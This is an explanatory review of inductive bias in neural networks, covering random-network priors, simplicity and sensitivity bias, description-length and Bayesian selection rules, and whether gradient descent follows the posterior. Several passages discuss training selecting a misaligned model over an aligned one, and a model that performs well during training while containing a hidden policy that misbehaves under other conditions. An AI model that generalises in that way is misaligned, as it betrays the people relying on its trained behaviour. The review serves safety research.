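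Kolmogorov complexity has to be estimated because no algorithm can compute it in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop. A common estimate is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds as it reads the table. Another is the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function.

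The bound implies that likely functions are simple, but a simple function can still be very unlikely. It also doesn't prove that any network is biased, since a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and they sampled networks to see whether the bias exists.

### Measuring the prior by sampling

Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible Boolean functions. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them. Without training the network, they drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

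In ten billion random draws of the weights, many functions appeared repeatedly, and their frequencies varied by as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size could reveal. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. Gaussian and uniform weight distributions with several different variances gave almost the same frequency curve.

The curve closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. With N = 2¹²⁸ functions, the r-th most likely function has

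P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

The formula has no adjustable constants. It gives the most likely function a probability of about 1.1% and implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. That range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

If the law holds over the whole range, the million most likely of the 10³⁸ functions have about 16% of the total probability. But half of the total belongs to functions less likely than the one ranked 2⁶⁴. A random network is therefore vastly more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, but it may well compute a complex one because there are so many of them.

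As the bound predicts, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how easily the output changes when the input does. These measures agreed only roughly with one another. The researchers then tried a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10. The labellings that the random network was more likely to produce were again simpler, in that small changes to an image altered its label less often.

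Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), presents Zipf's law as a universal pattern in these priors and proves that it is necessary for efficient learning. A flatter prior guarantees some error on new inputs, while a steeper one underfits many target functions.

### Why short formulas and narrow networks get more weight

Sampling shows that the bias exists but doesn't explain its cause. Mingard's thesis shows the cause in a fully connected network with discrete weights. Mingard proves a one-to-one correspondence between these networks and formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins terms by "or", and each term joins inputs or their negations by "and". XOR, for example, is "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)". The length of a function's shortest DNF formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm (overall size of the weights)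 with which the network can compute it.

A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units shows why formula length, weight size and probability are correlated. Each input weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each output weight is 0 or 1.

1. A hidden unit turns on when every input with weight 1 is 1 and every input with weight −1 is 0. It ignores inputs with weight 0, so it computes one "and" term.
2. The output is 1 when at least one hidden unit with output weight 1 is on, which joins the terms by "or".
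3. Every setting of the weights therefore spells out a DNF formula. The sum of the squared weights equals the number of non-zero weights, so a longer formula needs a larger norm.

There are 3⁴ × 2² = 324 settings, few enough to count by hand.

| Function | Shortest formula | Fewest non-zero weights | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | no terms | 0 | 81 |
| always 1 | one term with no conditions | 1 | 39 |
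| x₁ | x₁ | 2 | 25 |
| AND | x₁ and x₂ | 3 | 19 |
| OR | x₁ or x₂ | 4 | 6 |
| XOR | (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁) | 6 | 2 |

The other ten functions are versions of the last four with inputs swapped or negated, and they have the same counts. The prior falls each time the formula gets longer. "x₁" has 25 settings because one hidden unit can compute it alone. The other unit can be disconnected from the output, with any input weights, or it can compute a redundant term such as "x₁ and x₂". XOR requires exact settings for both units, which can vary only in which unit computes which term.

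In the thesis, the prior also exponentially favours functions with short DNF formulas. Weight decay strengthens this preference because penalising large weights in effect penalises long formulas.

The model also shows that a function's simplicity depends on the measure used. Parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd, is simple by Kolmogorov's measure because a very short program can compute it by reading the bits in turn and flipping the answer at each 1. But it is extremely complex by this network's measure, because parity's shortest DNF formula for seven inputs has 64 terms with seven conditions each.

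A similar count explains why a wide network gives substantial weight to functions that a much narrower one could compute. A network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 102,000 parameters, because each unit has 100 input weights, a bias and an output weight. If a network with five hidden units can compute f, the wide network can compute it by copying those five units, which fixes 510 parameters, and setting the output weights of the other 995 units to zero. The remaining 100,495 parameters can take any value, because they are the input weights and biases of units whose output weights are zero.

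If each parameter takes one of 16 equally likely values, then P(f) is at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁵, or 2⁻⁶⁰²⁰. This bound corresponds to 6,020 bits, whereas specifying all the parameters would take 408,000. Each further hidden unit adds only four bits to the 6,020, which are needed to set its output weight to zero.

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) developed the formal theory in *How uniform random weights induce non-uniform bias*. According to its subtitle, typical networks that fit their data generalise when a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) summarise Buzaglo and colleagues' result as a tight link between generalisation and the volume of parameter space consistent with the target function.

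A bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use shows what such a volume is worth. It applies to a learner that draws functions from the posterior. Let P(U) be the total prior probability of the functions that fit all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected error ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If the narrow network's function is the true one, P(U) is at least 2⁻⁶⁰²⁰. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the expected error is then at most about 8%, even though the network has twice as many parameters as examples. The bound applies to real training only if gradient descent picks functions roughly as this learner does.

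### Changing the prior

The activation function, the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum, strongly affects the prior. ReLU and threshold units, two common choices, affect it in opposite ways. A ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, while a threshold unit outputs only −1 or 1.

In very wide random networks without biases, the choice of activation function affects how often flipping one input bit changes the output. Two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit, with bits coded as −1 or 1, are 44 degrees apart. A random threshold unit applied directly to them gives different outputs with probability 44/180, or about 25%. Each ReLU layer placed before that unit shrinks the angle. Ten of them reduce it to 23 degrees, so flipping a bit changes the output only 13% of the time. Layers of threshold units widen the angle instead. Ten of them increase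 it to more than 89 degrees, so flipping a bit changes the output almost half the time, about as often as if the two inputs were unrelated.

Changing the scale of the weights can move a single architecture between these regimes. The tanh activation is nearly linear for small sums and flattens out near −1 and 1 for large ones, so a tanh unit with large weights behaves much like a threshold unit. By contrast, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number doesn't change how it classifies inputs, as was true of the two-weight threshold unit.

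Mingard's thesis describes the two regimes using the slope a in the simplicity bound. Increasing the variance of the initial weights moves the network from an "ordered" regime, where a = 1, to a "chaotic" one, where a is smaller. This affects learning by changing how much total probability each level of complexity gets. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, each with a probability of about 2^(−aK), so together they have about 2^((1−a)K). When a = 1, every level of complexity gets a similar share. When a = 0.8, each 20-bit function is still more likely than each 120-bit function, but the 120-bit functions together get about a million times as much probability as the 20-bit ones.

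This explains why the ten-layer network of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in a study later published in *Nature Communications*, learned simple targets less well when its initial weights were spread more widely. According to the thesis, a chaotic tanh network has a uniform prior in the limit of infinite depth, so it learns nothing about inputs it has not seen.

According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) proposed that simplicity bias depends on activation functions, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread). Teney and colleagues later designed activation functions that make a network favour complex functions instead. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of popular designs, and engineers can weaken or reverse it.

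In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) learned a small transformer's activation functions from data. They replaced its fixed non-linear functions with adjustable curves and tuned the curves on one task, using held-out data so that they would not just suit one set of weights. Then they froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On simple algorithmic tasks such as addition, the tuned designs learned two to three times faster than the standard one, and on some tasks they generalised better and varied much less between random seeds.

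These benefits rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where a tuned design often did worse than the standard transformer. On natural language and computer code, the improvements were small but transferred well between data sets. The gain in predicting the next token of children's stories, for example, was at most 2.4 percentage points. The standard transformer thus seems close to a good design for text but far from one for arithmetic. These results come from small trained models, so they show the combined effect of the prior and the training algorithm.

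### How one bias can help and harm

Transformers are strongly biased toward functions with low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity on N bits has sensitivity N on every input. Majority, which outputs whether there are more 1s than 0s, has sensitivity zero on most long inputs, because a single flip can change the output only when the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal.

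Kövér and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly computes a function with many inputs of zero sensitivity, once the inputs are long enough. Attention layers average over positions, so one bit among N influences the final position in proportion to about 1/N. Layer normalisation can amplify this influence because it divides by the spread of the activations, which may be close to zero. But the parameter settings that make the spread so small occupy very little volume, so for almost all settings the effect of a single bit fades as N grows. If the network must give its answers by a fixed margin, a change this small cannot reverse an answer.

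For a transformer with L layers of width D, the number of zero-sensitivity inputs is, with probability 1, at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

for all sufficiently large N. With four layers of width 64, this is N to the power 2.875. Parity has no such inputs, so for long inputs its prior probability is exactly zero. Earlier work had shown that transformers can express parity with specially chosen weights. A function can therefore belong to the model class and still have no prior probability, and then no amount of data can give it any posterior probability.

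The number of low-sensitivity functions does not by itself explain the bias, since a uniformly random Boolean function on long inputs has at least one zero-sensitivity input only about 63% of the time. However, the theorem concerns the limit of long inputs and gives no bound on how long is enough. It also rules out the function that copies the first bit, which transformers in the same paper learned easily at moderate lengths. They also learned majority but failed to learn parity.

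Low sensitivity should help when inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers and LSTMs trained on noisy inputs would recover the original function. They randomly flipped bits in the training strings but computed the labels from the original strings. For majority over an odd number of relevant bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also recovered a four-bit parity hidden among 20 bits more often than LSTMs did.

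For majority (with an odd number of bits) and parity, the best way to predict the label from the noisy string is to apply the original function to it. For most other functions, the best predictor is a different function. For example, if the function is AND on two bits and each bit is flipped 30% of the time, a noisy input of (1,1) has only a 0.7², or 49%, chance of having been (1,1) originally. The best guess is therefore 0 even for that input, so "always 0" is the best predictor, with an error rate of 25% compared with 25.5% for AND itself. The two are nearly tied on the noisy data, and a preference for simple functions also favors "always 0", which is the wrong function.

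Peters and colleagues prove that this is typical. A random function on n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2, but with 30% noise and large n, the best predictor's average sensitivity is only about 0.24n. They trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed to recover the original function.

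To separate the bias from ordinary loss minimisation, the researchers also built a case where the original function and a much less sensitive alternative were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the alternative. When the loss penalised low sensitivity, they learned the original function, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs, which lack the strong bias, also failed to learn the original function, because they memorised the training data. A learner without the harmful bias therefore still needs a bias towards the right function. The penalty also failed when the alternative was much more accurate on the noisy data, which is a problem with the objective rather than the prior. These effects needed quite high noise rates, which may be uncommon in natural data.

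Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on parity over a hidden half of d input bits. When some labels were wrong, the fully connected networks tended to memorise the errors, while transformers were better at finding the underlying rule. The fully connected networks did better when the labels were clean but the rule involved many bits. With ten times more data, the largest problem they solved reliably grew from 16 bits to 22. Transformers given the same number of training steps did best with only 8,000 examples, and failed beyond 10 bits when every example was new.

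Much of that failure came from slow training. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit problem, the transformer reached only 50.6% accuracy even on its training data, but it solved the problem completely when Paren trained it for more steps. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation and learning rates. The comparison is therefore between two training set-ups, and the prior may explain only part of the difference.

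Another of Paren's experiments relates more directly to the concern that networks learn unintended rules. Each input contained five easy features that matched the label 60% of the time and one harder feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most cases neither learned to use the reliable feature once it involved ten or more bits.

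### How much inductive bias a task needs

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, measure the bias a task requires in bits. They start from a broad distribution of hypotheses, usually ones that already fit the training data, and ask how rarely one of them does well on the test set:

I(ε) = −log₂(probability that a hypothesis has test error of at most ε)

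If half of the hypotheses are good enough, the task needs one more bit of guidance. If one in 1,024 is, it needs ten.

Good hypotheses can be too rare to find by sampling, so the researchers trained a number of models, fitted a curve to the distribution of their test errors, and used the curve's tail to estimate the probability of sampling a good hypothesis. They did this for two hypothesis spaces. One contained nine-layer fully connected neural networks trained from different random starting points. The other was a very broad space of smooth functions defined by a Gaussian kernel, a formula under which nearby inputs get similar outputs.

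| Task | Bits needed, kernel space | Bits needed, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

On this account, choosing neural networks over the kernel space supplies more than 2,000 bits for each of the two ordinary image tasks. It supplies far less for Omniglot, where a learner must learn a new character from a single example. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing neural networks contributes much more than choosing among their architectures.

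The absolute numbers deserve little confidence. No experiment could observe the event that the 327-bit figure describes, so the figure depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The same method gives AlexNet zero bits on CIFAR10, which means that random members of the fully connected space should do at least as well. Yet in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small AlexNet did far better on CIFAR10 than fully connected networks.

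The definition is useful even where the estimates are not, because any test of behaviour can replace test error. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, for example, 28 of the 270 transformers largely followed the nesting rule. A developer who wanted that rule would have needed about 3.3 more bits of guidance, relative to that mix of designs and seeds. The guidance could have come from different data, a different prior or a test that picked out the right models. Developers of large language models can't afford enough training runs to estimate the corresponding probability, and they have no agreed test for the behaviour they want.

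## What minimising a loss selects

A prior gives every function in the class a probability before training. Choosing one trained model also requires a rule for combining the prior with the data, and different rules can return different functions from the same class, prior and training set.

### Four selection rules

Suppose the two-weight threshold unit has a single training example, (0,1)→0. Three of its six functions fit this example: "always 0" (prior 1/4), "x₁" (prior 1/8), and "x₁ and not x₂" (prior 1/8). Their posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

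| Rule | What it returns | Choice after (0,1)→0 | Output on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training loss | any function with the smallest loss | three-way tie | undetermined |
| MAP | the function with the highest posterior probability | always 0 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | a random function, drawn with its posterior probability | any of the three | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Shortest total description | the function that gives the shortest description of itself and the data | always 0, if the code matches the prior | 0 |

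MAP and posterior sampling use the same probabilities, but MAP always selects a function that outputs 0 on (1,0), even though half of the posterior probability belongs to functions that output 1. The difference matters for safety. If a misaligned function has a posterior probability of 10% and an aligned one has 90%, MAP never returns the misaligned function, while sampling returns it in one training run out of ten.

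The shortest-description rule selects the hypothesis H that minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe H and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data D using H. With an efficient code, |D:H| is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the correct answers, where p is the probability the model gives each one. This sum is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use to train classifiers and language models, added up over the data set, so minimising the loss alone ignores |H|.

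If the code for hypotheses also matches the prior, so that |H| = log₂(1/P(H)), the MAP hypothesis has the shortest total description. In the example, "always 0" takes 2 bits and each of the others takes 3. If researchers choose a code unrelated to the architecture's prior, the hypothesis with the shortest total description may not be the MAP hypothesis.

### Probable weights and probable functions

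Training adjusts weights, and the most probable weights may not compute the most probable function. Suppose one setting of the weights has a posterior probability of 0.10 and is the only one that computes function A. Twenty other settings, each with a probability of 0.03, all compute function B. The most probable setting computes A, but B has a total probability of 0.60, six times that of A.

Wolpert (1993), in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, worked out what follows for ordinary training. With a Gaussian prior over weights, minimising the loss plus weight decay finds the MAP weights. To find the MAP function, training would need to minimise a different quantity:

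penalised loss + ln J(w)

J(w), the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the function changes when the weights move slightly away from w. The formula assumes that each function corresponds to one setting of the weights, apart from symmetries such as swapping two hidden units.

A unit with one weight w and output tanh(w) shows how large the correction can be. Let the prior density of w be proportional to exp(−0.2w²), with no data yet. The most probable weight is 0, which gives an output of 0. However, J(w) is 1/cosh²(w), so the density of the output is proportional to exp(−0.2w²) × cosh²(w). This density is highest near w = ±5, where the output is about ±0.9999 and the density is about 37 times as high as at 0. The peaks occur because tanh flattens at large weights, so it maps a wide range of them to a narrow range of outputs near ±1.

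Neither peak summarises this prior well. Outputs beyond ±0.999 have a combined probability of less than 2%, despite their high density. Measuring density over outputs instead of weights moves the peaks but doesn't change the probability of any range of outputs. Wolpert notes that, for the same reason, the correction has no effect on predictions averaged over the whole posterior. Building the correction into a new prior over weights would change those averages.

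The correction favours networks whose weights can vary a lot without changing the function much, and which therefore need few bits to specify. The same effect gave simple functions so much of the prior in wide networks. A procedure that only minimises a penalised loss ignores the volume of weights around the minimum, so volume can affect the result only through the search.

### How more data changes the winner

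When rules differ in both length and accuracy, the one that gives the shortest total description can change as the data set grows. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, and encoding the labels with it takes another 0.5 bits per example, which is about what a yes-or-no rule needs if it is right 89% of the time. A more robust rule takes 1,000 bits to describe but only 0.4 bits per example, as a rule with 92% accuracy would. The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, so its total description is shorter once there are more than 9,000 examples.

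A third rule could predict even better by using clues about where each example came from, which will be useless elsewhere. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.35 bits per example.

| Examples | Shortcut, total bits | Robust rule, total bits | Source-dependent rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 5,350 |
| 9,000 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 8,150 |
| 20,000 | 10,100 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
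| 80,000 | 40,100 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,100 | 81,000 | 75,000 |

The robust rule has the shortest description only when there are between 9,000 and 80,000 examples. Above 80,000, more data of the same kind moves the learner away from this rule.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks switch rules where this arithmetic predicts. The task was to classify images of handwritten digits as above or below 5. The digit's shape was the robust clue, and its colour was an easy but unreliable one. A watermark at the edge of the image was highly predictive but hard to learn, because the network had to memorise a bank of arbitrary patterns.

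To estimate the description length of each rule, the researchers shuffled every feature except one and trained networks on growing amounts of the shuffled data. At each stage they used the current network to encode the next block of labels. They took the extra bits used before the network had fully learned the rule as the rule's description length. A rule is simple on this measure if a network learns it from few examples. The final network's loss on held-out data gave the number of bits needed to encode each example's label. The researchers then trained new networks on the unshuffled images and found the data set size at which the networks began to rely more on one feature than another.

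Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across the configurations. Adding noise to the colour clue made networks stop relying on it sooner, and a larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch from digits to watermarks. As the theory predicted, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data.

The test is less independent than the correlation suggests, because both the predictions and the results come from training neural networks. It shows that how fast networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when several are available, but not that they minimise description length in an absolute sense. The candidate rules also shared no features, while the trained networks blended features near each switch. In realistic data, where many features are partly predictive, there may be no sharp switch.

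### The price of complexity in singular learning theory

In the example above, the cost of describing a rule was fixed. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models such as neural networks that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, the cost of complexity grows slowly with the data. The theory gives each region of parameter space a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the region's posterior weight before normalisation. With n examples it is approximately

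free energy = nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the best point in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this formula in their comparison of a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one.

λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss rises as w² around its minimum, the good weights lie within √ε of it and λ is 1/2. If it rises as w⁴, which is flatter, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A model with d weights that each affect the loss in the ordinary quadratic way therefore has λ = d/2, but a neural network can have a much lower value because it has many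 directions in which the loss hardly changes.

This also explains the term λ log n. Raising the average loss by 1/n makes n examples less likely by a factor of e, so only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best remain plausible given the data. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

Suppose a simple model has a loss of 0.50 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 nats and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 5,092 and 5,361, so the posterior favours the simple model. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 49,576, so the posterior favours the complex one. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about 42,600 examples.

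If both models had a loss of exactly 0.50, there would be no crossover. The simple model's advantage would be 40 log n, so every tenfold increase in data would multiply the odds in its favour by 10⁴⁰. More data therefore helps a complex aligned model only if that model predicts the training data better than the simple one.

The formula is an approximation for large n and concerns the Bayesian posterior, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which training followed a similar order. Transformers learning regression problems first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. However, this happened over training steps, which are not equivalent to new examples for a Bayesian learner.

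### When the correct network is not the optimum

So far, the better rule has been selected once there were enough data. But a wrong network can also score better on the objective than a correct one that the architecture can express. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) demonstrated this with strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it counts up for each a and down for each b, and it gives the right probabilities for strings of any length.

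They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds, on training sets of 500 to 10,000 strings. The network with the best validation loss, which had trained on 1,000 strings with up to 21 a's, scored 77.3% on tests with up to 1,500 a's. It handled every string with up to 72 a's, but at 73 its count had drifted enough that it accepted strings with one b too few. Its training loss was 0.358, the same as the hand-built network's to three decimal places. Without early stopping or a penalty, the best network reached a slightly lower loss of 0.357 but scored only 65%.

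Adding weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, put the hand-built network at an even greater disadvantage, because it needs weights as large as 254 to keep its counter from leaking. At the weakest penalty tested, the lowest value of the objective in the region explored around the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 around the best trained network.

Lan and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with |H|, the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions. In their code, 127 takes about 19 bits and 1/10 about 13, while 0.02234 takes 57 because it has to be written as 1,117/50,000. Weight decay instead gives 127 a penalty of 16,129 and 0.02234 a penalty of about 0.0005, even though a long string of decimals can store memorised data. With description length as the objective, the correct, hand-built network had a lower score than the trained one, about 3,920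 against 5,880. It also had the lowest score in the region explored around it, but that region was a two-dimensional slice through parameter space, so an incorrect network with a better score could exist elsewhere.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) searched for networks that minimise each objective. Description length changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and keeps those that score better. The starting population included a correct network, so if the search ended with a worse network, that network had scored better on the objective than the correct one.

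The table shows their results for two languages. Dyck-1 consists of properly nested parentheses, and Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so a network must also remember which kind was opened last. The test gap is the percentage by which the test loss exceeds the lowest possible value.

| Language and network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
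| Dyck-1, correct network | 113 | 1,544 | 1,657 | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1, chosen by description length | 113 | 1,544 | 1,657 | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1, chosen with L2 | 1,140 | 1,479 | 2,619 | 10.7% |
| Dyck-2, correct network | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 | 0.0% |
| Dyck-2, chosen by description length | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 | 2.0% |
| Dyck-2, chosen with L2 | 2,248 | 1,997 | 4,245 | 21.3% |

On Dyck-1, the L2 network encoded the training data in about 65 fewer bits by fitting chance patterns, but the network itself took over 1,000 more bits to describe. L2 regularisation barely penalised that extra complexity. Much of the poor performance came from letting the search add units and connections. When the researchers allowed only the weights and biases to change, the L2 gap on Dyck-1 fell to 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for description length.

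On Dyck-2, minimising description length selected a slightly wrong network. This network fits the data 9 bits worse than the 579-bit correct network, but its encoding is 252 bits shorter. The search restricted to weights found a correct network with 490 bits and essentially no test gap, but its total description is still longer than the wrong network's. If the wrong network's extra loss per string stayed constant, the training set would have to be nearly 19 times as large before the 490-bit network had the shorter total description. On a small fragment of English, the network selected by description length gave zero probability to some correct next words, which would have made its test loss infinite without a correction. These two runs are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations.

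Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from correct networks, using the standard penalties. On Dyck-1, an L2 penalty raised the test gap from 0.8% to 4.4%, but they tried only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have done less harm. All these experiments used tiny recurrent networks on artificial languages. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days, and nobody has shown that the method scales to large transformers.

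### Whether enough data makes the bias irrelevant

In Bayesian inference, the prior's influence normally fades as data accumulate if the prior gives the right hypothesis some probability. In the forum post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger, writing as evhub, disputed a conclusion he had heard from others that inductive bias would stop mattering as data sets and models grew.

Hubinger's argument rests on double descent. In some experiments with increasingly large models, test error falls, rises near the size at which a model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Beyond that size every model has zero training error, so Hubinger attributes the later improvement to inductive bias. In his simplified picture, a learner picks the MAP hypothesis from a class that keeps expanding. At first the larger class contains hypotheses that fit better, but eventually they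 fit the noise as well. Once many hypotheses fit perfectly, further expansion lets the learner choose one with a higher prior probability. If the prior favours simplicity, a larger model can then learn a simpler hypothesis than a smaller model does. Hubinger sees this as a reason to expect learned optimisers, which he regards as simple, compressed policies.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that double descent would occur on this account because the best hypothesis was missing from the earlier, smaller class. Bayesian methods tend to do badly when the class is misspecified in this way. Hubinger agreed that this was his model. The second fall in error therefore depends on the class as well as the prior, because a preference for simple hypotheses can't select one that the class leaves out, as the threshold unit's class leaves out XOR.

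Shah also pointed out that inductive bias matters less when a fixed model is given more data, and more when the model grows but the data stays fixed, because there are then more functions to choose from and no extra information for choosing among them. He expected powerful AI systems to be far too small to fit all their training data, in which case an argument about models with zero training error would not apply to them. Another commenter, samsamoa, added that double descent disappears when engineers stop training as soon as validation performance stops improving.

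These objections weaken the argument from double descent, but a narrower form of Hubinger's conclusion holds without that argument. Data can overrule the prior only between hypotheses that make different predictions about those data. In the threshold unit, OR is exactly twice as probable as "x₁" after one copy of (1,0)→1, and it would still be after a million copies. Similarly, more examples of situations where an aligned model and a misaligned one agree would not help distinguish them.

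The kind of simplicity the bias favours also matters. John Maxwell, in the same discussion, observed that people use "simple" for both smooth functions and functions with short descriptions. Weight decay makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens its description without making it smoother. The two kinds conflict in Lan and colleagues' hand-built LSTM, which has a short description but huge weights. Evidence that training favours smooth functions therefore does not yet show that it favours compact search procedures.

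### Language models with the same loss

Language models rarely reach zero training loss, because text is never fully predictable, and they see so much of it that their loss on training text is close to their loss on new text. Inductive bias can still affect which model training produces. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* using artificial text from known random grammars, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss and generate as much new text as they needed.

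Researchers trained one transformer normally and another of the same size with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206, and the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure scored 89.9% with the normal model and 83.1% with the other. A classifier given the exact word probabilities instead of activations, as a perfect lookup table would supply them, scored 71.2%.

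All three models gave nearly the same predictions, so the differences lay in how they represented the text. The experiment shows that models with equal loss can be differently prepared for further training. It doesn't show that they would respond differently to the same unusual input. Liu and colleagues also found that models performed better on the later tasks when they were in flatter parts of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less.

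Reizinger and colleagues state the broader thesis in the title of their 2024 position paper, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite it, among other work, to support the point that many low-loss settings of the weights can satisfy the training objective equally well.

More recent experiments use ordinary text and larger models. Pretraining averages the losses from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Nexus* that the same average can come from weights that are close to the best ones for every source, or from a compromise that is far from all of them. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the expected loss on a new source exceeds the training loss by an amount proportional to the spread of the sources' best weights. Their optimiser, Nexus, reduces this spread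 by favouring updates that help several sources at once.

In models from 130 million to three billion parameters, Nexus reached nearly the same training loss as standard optimisers and did better on later tasks in almost every setting. With three billion parameters, it improved accuracy by 15% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 8% on MATH500 (harder mathematics) and 4% on HumanEval (programming). Chen and colleagues were testing their own method. Their results show that loss alone doesn't determine performance, but because they measure capability, they don't directly show whether models with equal loss differ in their goals.

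Other work finds considerable agreement between models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares six seeds of each of three architectures and finds that they pass through similar stages, relying first on very short word sequences and then on longer ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how closely models that differ only in their seed agree about the next token. The models agreed early on and then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, so average agreement may overstate how similar models are in unusual situations.

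Models that behave alike don't necessarily use the same mechanisms either. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that copies of a 14-million-parameter language model made very similar progress in learning to resolve ambiguous words, but the attention heads (components that move information between words) most important for the task were in different layers across copies. Such differences may or may not affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

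*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses deliberately artificial constructions to show one way that hidden differences could matter. If a model approximates a mixture of policies, each for different conditions, training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. The model can then do well throughout training and still contain a policy that behaves badly under other conditions.

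## Whether gradient descent follows the prior

The class, the prior and the data fix a posterior, but developers get their model from an optimiser. If the optimiser returned each function about as often as the posterior does, anyone who knew the class and the prior could predict the outcome of training without following its steps. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write this hypothesis as

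P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S)

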